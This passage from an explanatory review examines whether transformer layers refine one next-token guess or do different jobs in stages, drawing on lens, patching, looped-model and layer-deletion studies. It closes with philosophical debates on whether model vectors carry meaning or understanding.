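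When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, so the remaining layers could evidently still collect the right options from the question. When they patched a late layer, the model answered the multiple-choice question with "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, the switch came at about the layer that the tuned lens had indicated. In Llama 3 8B, the lens indicated too late a layer, partly because "neutral" and lower-case letters were among the top guesses and kept the permitted options from filling the top ranks until later.

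The experiment shows when the set of possible answers becomes fixed at that position. It fits the hypothesis less well than the word-frequency results do, because finding the permitted options and choosing between them look like two separate tasks rather than two rounds of the same task.

### Whether the early guess belongs to the model

A sceptic can reply that the guess of "the" at layer 1 comes from the lens, not the model. The lens's training objective makes this a serious worry. If a hidden state contained no information about the next token, the lens would have to give the same prediction every time. The fixed prediction with the lowest average KL divergence is the average of the model's final predictions. Its top entry would be one of the most common words in the language, which is the pattern that Gupta and colleagues report.

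They offer three replies. The first is that they trained the lens in the same way for every layer, yet common words dominate only in the early ones. This is inconclusive, since a lens that falls back on word frequency when it has little information would also do so mainly in early layers. The second is that the average probability the lens gives each token closely matches the average the model gives it in its final output. But a lens that relied only on frequency would match those averages perfectly.

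Their retraining experiment is more persuasive. They trained a new lens for Pythia-6.9B and cut the weight of the word "the" in the training loss by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a far less common word. "The" was still the second most common early guess, though it should have almost vanished if the lens merely reproduced the frequencies in its training. This is good evidence that early hidden states favour "the", but the experiment tested only that word and left the other common tokens at full weight.

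The logit lens does not confirm the result, because its top guesses in early layers come mostly from the tens of thousands of rarer tokens. Gupta and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the logit lens's known failures in early layers, but it means that the early guess is visible only after a learned correction. It is safer to conclude that, after one layer, a hidden state contains enough information to support little more than a guess at a common word. Calling this the model's own guess goes beyond that evidence, because the later layers work from the hidden state and never receive the lens's output.

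### Whether a replaced guess has been refined

Even if the early guesses are real, later layers replace 80% of them. Changing "the" to "Monmouth" seems closer to discarding a guess than to refining it.

The best defence of this view is to look at the whole prediction instead of only its most probable word. If "the" has a probability of 0.06 and "water" has 0.05, a small change can put "water" on top and be recorded as a replaced guess. Jastrzębski and colleagues found something similar in image networks, where late blocks corrected many pictures that the network had been close to classifying correctly. A good estimate should also change when new evidence comes in. Someone who knows only that a sentence is in English should bet on a common word, and should abandon the bet after reading the sentence. By this standard, the test is whether the loss keeps falling from layer to layer, as it did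 in GPT-2 XL.

This defence works, but it weakens the hypothesis. Any process that ends in a good prediction will probably have more of the answer available in its later steps, even if each step does a different task. If "refinement" only means that later hidden states allow better predictions, it doesn't distinguish this view from its rivals.

A stricter version would require the layers to perform the same kind of operation, so that a single layer could be reused. Jastrzębski and colleagues held that a truly iterative procedure has to apply the same function each time. They ran the last block of a trained ResNet for 20 extra steps, after scaling down its output to stop the values from exploding. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 of them, and the loss on the test set went up. Networks trained with shared blocks from the start generally did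 worse unless each step had its own normalization.

### Models that run the same layers repeatedly

Looped language models are built around this idea. They pass each token through the same block of layers several times. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, describe three parts: a prelude that runs once, a core that repeats, and a coda that runs once and makes the prediction. A model with two prelude layers, four core layers and two coda layers has an effective depth of 2 + 4×4 + 2 = 20 layers when it loops four times. Some models can stop early on easy tokens and loop longer on hard ones. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, has this 2-4-2 layout and starts its loop from a random vector (*Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, 2025).

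These models avoid much of the trouble with lenses. Every loop ends at the same place in the network, so the model's own output layers can turn the result of any loop into a prediction. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) did this for eight models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. For each token in an answer, they recorded the first loop after which the top prediction never changed. They also measured how well each loop predicted the next token of the prompt, where the correct token is known.

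| Model | Layers per loop | Answer tokens settled in loop 1 | Accuracy on prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro (two sizes) | 24 or 48 | 76–89% | Best at loop 3 or 4, then falls |
| Ouro-Thinking (two sizes) | 24 or 48 | 76–89% | Usually best at loop 1 or 2, then falls |
| Parcae | 8 | 76–89% | Rises slightly, then flat |
| Rec-OLMo | 6 | 76–89% | Rises slightly, then flat |
| LoopUS | 25 | 33%, then 96% by loop 2 | Large gain from one further loop, then flat |
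| Huginn | 4 | 33%, then 90% by loops 8–11 | Rises until about loop 10, then flat |

In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73 to 88% of the total change in the predictions came after the top token had settled, and that token's lead over the runner-up kept growing. This is refinement in the plain sense of keeping a guess and strengthening it. But one loop of Ouro contains as many layers as an ordinary model, so it mostly reaches its guess before any repetition. Huginn, with only four layers per loop, comes closest to improving a guess gradually, and its accuracy on prompt tokens rose from 45% to 62%. Loop size can't fully explain the difference, though, since Rec-OLMo loops just six layers and its top token still settles early.

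Running more loops does not always help. The developers trained Ouro with four loops, and when Olszowiec and colleagues ran the smaller version for six, its accuracy fell from 60.5% to 58.0%. The Ouro-Thinking models, which had further training for reasoning, mostly got worse from the start. In the smaller one, the loops spoiled 9.1% of predictions that had been right and corrected 7.0% that had been wrong. These figures measure how well the models predict the text of a prompt, not how well they solve problems. The top prediction also changed almost as often on easier mathematics problems as on harder ones, which is surprising if the loops are a form of extra thought.

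Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, explain part of the difference between models. Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama add the original input again in every loop, and their hidden states soon reach a fixed point, where another loop changes almost nothing. Ouro receives the input only once, and its states keep drifting. In a simplified form that leaves out the nonlinear part, a loop of the stable kind computes

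x_next = ρx + Be

where x is the state, e is the embedded input, B is a learned matrix and ρ controls how much of the old state survives. If ρ is 0.25, the influence of the starting state shrinks by three quarters with each loop, and x approaches Be / (1 − 0.25). If ρ is 1, x grows by Be every time and never settles. Blayney and colleagues trained small models that differed only in ρ. With ρ = 1, predictions deteriorated when they ran more loops than the model had seen in training, while the model with ρ = 0.25 stayed stable.

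At a fixed point, further loops preserve a good guess but no longer refine it. Much of the path to that point may even be predictable. *Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models* (November 2026) trained a predictor to estimate a late hidden state from the first loop. In one 12-loop model, the researchers ran loop 1, jumped to a prediction of the state after loop 11 and then ran loop 12. This gave a lower loss than stopping early with a learned readout of the same size. The last loop still improved accuracy on questions that require three lookups in a row, so the predictor did not replace all of the computation.

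Other designs behave less smoothly. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) adapts a 27-billion-parameter model to run its entire stack of layers up to four times per token and carry its hidden states forward to the next token. Aviss reports that these states reorganized sharply instead of steadily approaching an answer, and that extra passes could spoil correct answers as well as fix wrong ones. The model scored 61% on a set of difficult science questions, 15 points above a comparable model without the mechanism. But an outside procedure chose the best number of passes for each question, so that score is an upper limit on what the design could achieve by itself.

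The hypothesis fits least well within a single loop. When Blayney and colleagues compared the layers within a loop, they found that each one settled at its own fixed point, so the hidden state repeats the same cycle in every loop. In most of the models, attention patterns over one cycle resembled those of an ordinary transformer from its first layer to its last. In Ouro, which has no separate layers for producing the output, the logit lens's accuracy falls and then rises within each later loop. The first layers undo some of the previous loop's progress towards a next-token prediction, and the last layers restore it.

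## The view that layers do different jobs in sequence

The repeating cycle that Blayney and colleagues found fits a third view, in which early layers prepare information for later ones, and only the later layers work on predicting the next token.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose four stages of processing. The model first joins tokens into words and names. It then builds features that depend on context, turns those features into a prediction, and finally sharpens the prediction by removing what doesn't belong. They present the stages as a hypothesis and the boundaries between them as approximate. One layer can take part in several stages, and individual tokens may follow different paths.

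### Deleting and swapping layers

The hypothesis came from a test of how well a model still works after its layers are altered. Lad and colleagues first studied GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and later added small Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, for 16 in all. They used a million tokens of text from the Pile, a large public collection. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, they either deleted one layer, so that the hidden state went straight to the next, or swapped two neighbouring layers.

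The damaged models kept 72 to 95% of their top predictions with no retraining. The middle layers were the least sensitive, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. Intervening on the first layer was catastrophic in every model. The predictions then had very high entropy, with probability spread thinly over many tokens. In some models, swapping the last two layers did similar damage.

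The running sum explains how a swap can do so little. If f and g are the updates from two neighbouring layers, the two orders give

normal: h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

swapped: h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

The outputs of the two layer orders are nearly equal when neither layer's update changes much in response to the other's. The result therefore suggests that neighbouring middle layers depend little on each other's output, as the refinement view predicts. But it is also compatible with stages that each span many layers, because most swaps would then exchange two layers from the same stage.

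Robustness also depends on the length of the answer. If a damaged model picks the same token as the intact one 95% of the time and the changes are independent, a 20-token answer comes out unchanged only about 36% of the time. Csordás and colleagues point out that mathematics was the exception to this robustness in several studies that removed or reordered layers. One would most expect layers to build on each other when a problem has several steps.

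### Joining tokens into words

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits rarer words into pieces that often mean nothing by themselves. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Because of the causal mask, only the last piece's position can use all four, so the model has to combine them into a word there.

Lad and colleagues cite attention patterns as evidence for this first stage. Heads in early layers put most of their weight on the nearest tokens, and this local focus weakens with depth. One head in an early layer of Pythia 2.8B links the last piece of a word most strongly to its first piece, but doesn't link unrelated tokens this way. Csordás and colleagues object that the weakening local focus is ambiguous, since later layers might simply spread their attention over more tokens.

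Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested the process more directly, mainly in Llama 2 7B. They split words that the model normally receives as one token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the hidden state at the last piece with every row of the embedding table. They used this table instead of the unembedding because they wanted to identify the word the model had just received, not the next one. By layer 15 of 32, the closest row belonged to the original word more than 80% of the time. With misspelled words, the model recovered the correct word in about 40% of cases.

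Words that actually take several tokens have no row of their own to compare the hidden state with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the state into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in up to 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state worked. The model may have no unified representation of those words, or the prompt may be an imperfect way to extract it.

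The mechanism seems to have two steps. In the first two or three layers, the last piece of a word attends strongly to the earlier piece, and that attention then drops by up to 90%. Then feed-forward networks add a vector for the complete word, which appears in their outputs a few layers before it dominates the hidden state. When Kaplan and colleagues removed only the feed-forward outputs that matched the complete word, in about 5% of layers, the share of recoverable words fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of outputs at random had almost no effect.

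That drop is less impressive than it looks, because Kaplan and colleagues used the same kind of lens to select the outputs and to score the result. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, they split the names of countries into pieces and asked the model for the capitals, which it gave correctly 88% of the time. Removing random outputs reduced this to 74%, and removing the outputs that matched the country's name reduced it to 41%. The model evidently uses the reassembled name to answer.

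As a model builds a representation of a word, the word's individual tokens become harder to identify. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token and its neighbours from a hidden state. At most positions, the probes were accurate through the early layers. At the last token of a word or a name such as "Star Wars", their accuracy fell sharply for both that token and the earlier ones.

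Feucht and colleagues turned this into a score for any sequence of tokens. For each probe, they took the drop in the probability of the correct token between an early and a later layer:

δ = P(correct token, layer 1) − P(correct token, layer 9)

The score averages these drops, counting drops for forgotten tokens inside the sequence as positive and those outside it as negative. A high score should therefore mark a group of tokens that the model treats as one unit. On 500 Wikipedia articles, about 45% of the sequences extracted from Llama 2 were multi-token words or names, but the method found fewer than 2% of all such words. For Llama 3, only 5% of the extracted sequences were words or names, though some of the rest were plausible units such as "gold medalists". The evidence for erasure is clearer than the evidence for the vocabulary derived from it. But a failed probe doesn't prove that the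 information is gone, because it may have moved to directions that the probe doesn't use.

These results are a problem for the idea that every layer improves the same guess about the next word. When the vector at "astern" comes to represent "northeastern", the model has identified the word it just received. This should help it predict the next word, which might be "Brazil", but it is a different task from adjusting a prediction. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the current word became harder to recover after the middle layers, possibly because the hidden state had begun to represent the next token instead.

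### Building features

In the second stage, the model computes properties that depend on context, such as the different senses of "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. Over the same early and middle layers, the logit lens gave high-entropy predictions. Lad and colleagues infer that the model represents a word's sense well before its predictions narrow to a particular next token.

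The probe results are good evidence that the information is there. The evidence that early layers don't yet move towards the prediction is weaker, because the logit lens is unreliable in those layers. Even with that lens, Brothers and colleagues found that the loss on idioms fell at almost every layer of GPT-2 XL, so the model seems to make some progress towards the prediction while it builds features.

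### Turning features into a prediction, and sharpening it

For the last two stages, Lad and colleagues looked at individual neurons in the feed-forward networks. Multiplying a neuron's output vector, w_out, by the unembedding gives its direct effect on the score of every token:

effect on logits = W_U w_out

Most neurons have a small effect on many tokens. A "prediction neuron" strongly raises the scores of a few tokens, and a "suppression neuron" strongly lowers the scores of a few. In the 16 models, prediction neurons began to appear around the middle layers and were most common about 85% of the way through. Suppression neurons outnumbered them in the final layers. The logit lens's prediction moved towards the model's final prediction fastest in the layers where prediction neurons were becoming common.

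Lad and colleagues think that prediction neurons work as an ensemble, in which many weak signals combine into a good prediction. They tested this on GPT-2 XL by training probes to predict, from 24 tokens of text, whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that combined several prediction neurons did better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top guess. The comparison with the model favors the probes, because they were trained for this one question while the model has to choose among all tokens. But the advantage of groups over single neurons fits the idea of an ensemble, which would help explain why losing one layer matters so little.

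The evidence for sharpening includes an experiment in which Lad and colleagues ran a block of five layers twice. When the block came from the second half of the model, the final prediction had lower entropy than usual, and repeating layers at 80 to 90% of the depth also improved scores on standard tests. This supports the refinement view as much as the staged one, since running the same layers again gave more of the same improvement. Jastrzębski and colleagues had said that a truly iterative procedure should allow roughly this kind of reuse.

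The final layers don't always sharpen the prediction, however. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, gave models short stories about families and applied the logit lens at the point where the answer was due. In almost all the models, family words such as "grandson" were highly probable about two thirds of the way through the layers, then lost probability in the last layers as entropy rose. Curth and colleagues suggest that the last layers may correct overconfidence. In one model, the unfamiliar prompt format may explain part of the effect, because its final prediction was often a blank line to fill in.

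### A break near the middle

Csordás and colleagues provide stronger evidence that layers change their role, from larger and newer models. They studied Llama 3.1, with up to 405 billion parameters, and Qwen 3, with up to 32 billion. They began by measuring how much each layer changes the residual stream:

relative contribution = ‖a + m‖ / ‖h‖

a and m are the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP, and h is the hidden state that enters the layer. In Llama 3.1 70B, the contributions were fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers.

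Each layer's relative contribution would decline somewhat even if every layer did the same job, because the sum it adds to gets longer. If each layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it, the stream would have length 2 after four layers and length 8 after 64, so the next layer's relative contribution would fall from 0.5 to 0.125. But this decline would be smooth, with no sudden drop at the midpoint.

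The direction of the updates changed at the same place. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the stream it was added to. A negative value suggests that the layer is removing something from the stream, and a positive value suggests that it is strengthening what is already there. After a short positive phase near the start, the values were negative for most of the first half and positive from the middle on.

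Their main experiment skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the output of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, though it mattered for the current prediction. These layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction in parallel instead of building on one another. The researchers then skipped a layer only up to some point in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after that point. In this test, skipping layers in the second half changed almost nothing, apart from a few layers at the very top.

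The architecture explains part of this, since a layer near the top has few layers above it in which attention could pass its output to later tokens. But Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and a layer just past the middle still has almost 40 above it. The model makes so little use of them because of how it was trained.

Most of these measurements used ten problems from GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. Csordás and colleagues partly made up for this by recording the largest effect at any position in any problem, so a low value means that even the most affected position changed little. Tests on ten similar problems could still miss a mechanism that models use for other kinds of text. Qwen 3 32B was also an exception. Its early layers mostly gathered information without using each other's results from earlier positions, and the model started to combine information across positions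 only at around layer 40.

Deeper models may spread the same sequence of jobs over more layers. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of a 48-layer Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 28-layer one. Layers matched best at the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model. They concluded that the deeper model performs the same computation in smaller steps, though they tested only one pair of models.

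### Whether harder inputs use more depth

If layers build on each other's results, a problem with more steps should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e_ℓ:

d = Σ ℓ·e_ℓ / Σ e_ℓ

They measured importance by a layer's effect on later tokens. They used 20 examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 for each number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain several facts. The score stayed about the same from the easiest questions to the hardest. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) reached a similar conclusion for Qwen 2.5 models in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* The share of layers in use hardly changed between everyday reasoning, school maths and competition maths, or after training on long written-out reasoning. Hu, Zhou and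 Zhang attribute the better results of reasoning models to longer text, not to deeper processing of each token.

Other researchers report that the depth at which predictions form does vary from word to word. Gupta and colleagues found that words like "the" reach the top of the ranking many layers before nouns and verbs do. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, saw the same pattern in newer reasoning models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. They counted a token as settled once the logit lens's prediction came close to the final one. In an example from one of these models, words such as "and" and "is" settled in fairly early layers, while results after a plus or equals sign settled late. Answers in which more tokens settled in roughly the last 15% of layers were more often correct. The 32 correlations averaged 0.69, but each came from only five groups of answers,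 and two were negative.

These findings seem to conflict because the studies measured different things. Gupta and Chen and their colleagues measured when the answer becomes readable at its own position, while the depth score of Csordás and colleagues measures which layers affect the computation at later positions.

A two-layer version of the "bank" model illustrates the difference. Suppose the second layer always adds (0, 1). In one text, the vector after layer 1 is (1.5, 2.5), so the logit lens already favours "water" with a probability of 0.73, and layer 2 raises this to 0.88. In another text, the vector after layer 1 is (2, 1.5), so the lens favours "account" with a probability of 0.62, and layer 2 switches the top guess to "water", also with 0.62. The top guess settles after layer 1 in the first text and after layer 2 in the second. But layer 2 is the last layer, so no later token can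 use its output. A measure of readability would therefore show that the second text needs more depth, even though a measure of influence on later tokens would show no difference between the texts.

"Harder" here can also mean either harder to predict or needing more steps of reasoning. A noun is harder to predict than "the", but it may not need more steps. And when a researcher averages over the tokens in a long answer, most of them may be easy even if the problem is hard.

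Curth and colleagues designed their family stories to avoid these complications. Each story is a chain of two to ten relations that ends just before a one-word answer, as in "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", where the answer is "grandson". The number of relations sets the difficulty, and the model has to produce the whole answer in one forward pass. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families. In most small models, the logit lens's accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains. In several of the largest, including Llama 3.1 8B, it rose several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

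They also changed one relation in a story and used activation patching to trace that information through the network. In longer stories, the information generally moved from its own position to later ones at earlier layers than in shorter stories. It also tended to reach the last position at an earlier layer, although this effect disappeared when the stories used more kinds of relations.

So the depth score may miss extra work. Suppose an easy problem depends equally on layers 10 to 20 and a hard one on layers 6 to 20. The hard problem uses 15 layers instead of 11, but its depth score is 13 instead of 15 because the four extra layers are early. A flat score is good evidence that the work doesn't shift to later layers, but weaker evidence that the amount of work stays the same.

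Training can make models more flexible in how many layers they use. When Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, longer chains clearly took more layers to solve. These models also lost their general ability to model language and did worse on chains longer than those in training. When the researchers adjusted only the attention matrices, the models kept both abilities, but the answer appeared at about the same depth for short and long chains. Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, whereas a Llama model that they retrained on arithmetic mostly did not. A general language model may have little room to change how it uses its layers, because they also have to process every other kind of text.

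On present evidence, general models adapt their depth somewhat, mostly when the models are larger and the tasks are cleanly designed. None of this evidence suggests that they solve long problems by giving each step its own layer.

### How far both views can hold

Most of the evidence fits a compromise in which the first half of a model builds representations and the second half refines them. Refinement alone can't explain the early layers, where the model assembles words and where removing a single layer can ruin the output. A strict sequence of stages is harder to reconcile with the later layers, because those layers depend little on each other and some can be repeated with good results.

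The last two stages seem especially hard to separate. In the "bank" example, raising the score of "water" by 1 has exactly the same effect as lowering that of "account" by 1, so prediction and suppression neurons may be two ways of doing the same job. Much of that job can happen late. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) reports that in five of six models, more than half of the tokens settled in the top quarter of the layers, and in gpt-oss-20B, 85% did.

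"Half" should not be taken literally, though. Hu and colleagues located the point where building gives way to refining in three ways. For the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B, they got these positions, as a share of the total depth:

| Sign that refinement has begun | Everyday reasoning | School maths | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers start to strengthen the stream instead of erasing from it | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
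| The logit lens's KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| The lens's top five tokens overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The turning point varies far more between the three measures than between the three tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one small model, the turning point on the KL measure was layer 1 for school maths and layer 24 for competition maths. The change is probably gradual, with different signs of it appearing at different depths.

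Researchers could distinguish between the two views by moving layers much further than Lad and colleagues did. For example, they could replace one layer with a copy of another eight layers away and measure the damage to the current prediction and to later ones. If all layers do the same job, the damage should depend mainly on the distance between the two layers, but if there are stages, it should increase sharply when the layers come from different stages. The copy would need a learned linear correction before and after it, like the one in the tuned lens, because the two layers might encode the same features differently.

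The dispute over whether models use more depth for harder problems needs a separate test. Researchers could take questions about family stories that a model answers correctly and skip one layer at a time, first at the last position only and then at the earlier positions only. They could then count the layers that each answer depends on. If answers about ten-link stories depend on layers that answers about two-link stories don't need, the model uses more depth for harder problems, whether those layers come early or late.

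## The view that a vector is not yet understanding

Some linguists and philosophers would deny that the model understands anything even if researchers knew exactly which layers build features and which adjust the prediction, because an account of how one vector turns into another does not establish what any of the vectors is about. Others accept that vectors can represent things but hold that understanding requires more than a good representation.

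### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no system can learn meaning from form alone. By form they mean whatever is observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents:

M ⊆ E × I

Each pair (e, i) in M matches an expression e with an intent i that a speaker uses e to convey, and understanding e means recovering i. Intents concern things outside language, such as getting someone to open a window. Text contains only the expressions, so a system that learns from text alone never receives an example of the relation it would have to learn.

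Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place, which works for small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus can send congratulations, which may satisfy A, but it couldn't build the catapult because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would fail to help.

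They also answer the objection that a network's vectors are themselves meanings. They argue that the vectors capture how similar words are, which only weakly reflects what the words mean, and that the vectors would not be enough to build a catapult.

The story contains both a prediction and a definition. The prediction looked good in 2020, when Bender and Koller tried the plea for help on GPT-2 and one reply was "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give usable advice about bears, so that failure no longer supports the argument, but their success doesn't refute the definition. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. A large model learns from the writing of millions, including people who have encountered bears, and many current models also learn from images and human ratings. The point about the missing half of each pair still stands, since it concerns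 where a model's words get their meaning rather than how useful they are.

### What connects a vector to a thing

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no language could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every entry leads only to more Chinese words. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same question about language models. A model's vectors are less arbitrary than a dictionary's symbols, because training gives similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts, but this similarity relates vectors only to other vectors.

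In the "bank" example, the vectors for "river" and "water" were (0, 2) and (0, 1), and those for "savings" and "account" were (2, 0) and (1, 0). If the two components of every vector are swapped, "river" trades places with "savings" and "water" with "account", but the pattern of dot products and probabilities stays the same. Nothing in the numbers determines which pair is about rivers and which is about money. A real vocabulary is far less symmetrical, so its pattern can probably be matched to the world in far fewer ways, but some further fact would still be needed to make the pattern about the world at all.

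Researchers use "grounding" for several kinds of connection, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the representation of "dog" to | What still needs a link to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs | Nothing |
| Sensorimotor | Sights, sounds and movements represented in the same system | Those sensory and motor representations |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" | The other words |
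| Communicative | Another speaker's interpretation of the word | Both speakers' representations |
| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a knowledge base | The entries in the knowledge base |

They conclude that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. The final version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for it. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire. A history of selection must also have given the state the function of carrying that information, just as hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood kept animals alive. Functions also make error possible. For example, a cell in the visual cortex whose function is to detect edges misrepresents the scene when it fires with no edge present.

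Text-only models get their information about the world through people. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to the way most people can talk about enriched uranium without having been near any. To show that a model's internal states have the function of tracking facts about the world, they rely mainly on training that follows the next-token stage. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers solely for accuracy, and training makes the preferred answers more likely. Internal states then persist because they help the model get facts right, so tracking those facts becomes their function, even if the model still makes mistakes. More tentatively, they argue that next-token training can sometimes give states this function too, as when a small network learned to track the board from transcripts of Othello games.

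Training on images doesn't automatically give a model referential grounding. CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, achieves sensorimotor grounding by connecting word vectors to picture vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that it achieves referential grounding, because its training rewarded only correct matches.

Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is too marginal a procedure to give a model's states meaning if they had none before. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that what makes a model impressive is a separate question from what gives its states meaning. A harder problem is that judges reward what they believe, so training would preserve a state that tracks their opinions as readily as one that tracks the facts, and more readily where the two differ. Training on results that don't depend on opinion, such as whether a program runs, largely avoids this.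 Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the grounding problem remains unsolved.

When Coelho Mollo and Millière discussed their theory in a post for the Brains Blog, one reader asked how a model's states differ from those of an industrial controller, which engineers also tune until it behaves well. The theory is compatible with this comparison because, as they stress in the post, a system can have states with content and still not understand language. But *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding, and whether models might do just as well without it.

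The theory also limits what anyone can learn by inspecting vectors. An untrained model's random weights could happen to match those of a trained model. The two models would then compute identical vectors for every text, so no probe or patching experiment could tell them apart. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained model's vectors would be about nothing, because no selection shaped them.

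### Features, facts and rules

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz look for understanding in a model's internal organization instead of its history. Many philosophers hold that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. Beckmann and Queloz look for such connections inside models and sort them into three levels.

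At the lowest level, which they call conceptual understanding, a feature connects many descriptions of one thing. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found one such feature, a direction in the hidden states of the 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. The feature also influences what the model writes. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model wrote that it was the bridge.

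The middle level consists of facts that connect features. Weights in a feed-forward network can link the bridge feature to one for San Francisco, so that a mention of the bridge adds the city's feature to the residual stream.

At the highest level, a compact mechanism replaces memorized cases. The main example is a one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The network soon answered all its training questions correctly but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new questions shot up to nearly 100%. It had learned to treat numbers as angles and, in simplified form, to score each possible answer c by

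score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where the sum covers five values of k. The right answer makes every cosine equal to 1. With k = 1 alone, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, almost as much as 13. With k = 40, to take another value, 14 would score −0.61, but 78 would score 0.998. Adding several such terms leaves only 13 with a high score in all of them. A penalty on large weights then cleared away the memorized answers.

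On this account, a good vector reaches only the lowest level. A hidden state can contain features for both the bridge and San Francisco, but the weights hold the connection that will bring up the city next time. The addition network is a clearer example. If 55 + 71 was among its training questions, its final vector favoured 13 both before and after it learned the general method. The way the network computed that vector changed, as Nanda and colleagues established by testing new sums and disabling parts of the network.

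Beckmann and Queloz think language models contain mechanisms at all three levels, alongside memorized answers and shortcuts, and they do not conclude that models lack understanding. To add 36 and 59, for instance, Claude 3.5 combined a rough estimate of 92 with separate calculations of the last digits. They also cite Merullo and colleagues (2025), who removed the weights that matter for only a few inputs. The models lost much of their ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but their logical reasoning largely survived. The same model can therefore recall one answer and work out another, and a correct answer is not enough to tell which it did.

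### Words as sums of features or points in a network

Beckmann and Queloz treat features as the units from which understanding starts. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, questions whether features are the basic units of meaning and defends holism, the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to the other words in the language. Embeddings seem to work this way. No single number in the vector for "king" has a clear meaning, but the vector lies near those for "queen" and "prince". Two models can give "king" entirely different coordinates, and researchers still treat them as representing the word in the same way if its nearest neighbours are the same.

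Sparse autoencoders seem to threaten this picture. These are separate networks that rebuild a hidden state h from a large stock of directions, only a few of which they use at a time. Leaving out a constant term,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's strength. Training penalizes both reconstruction errors and the total strength of the features, which keeps most strengths at zero. Many of the resulting directions correspond to a recognizable subject, and Templeton and colleagues found the bridge feature with this method.

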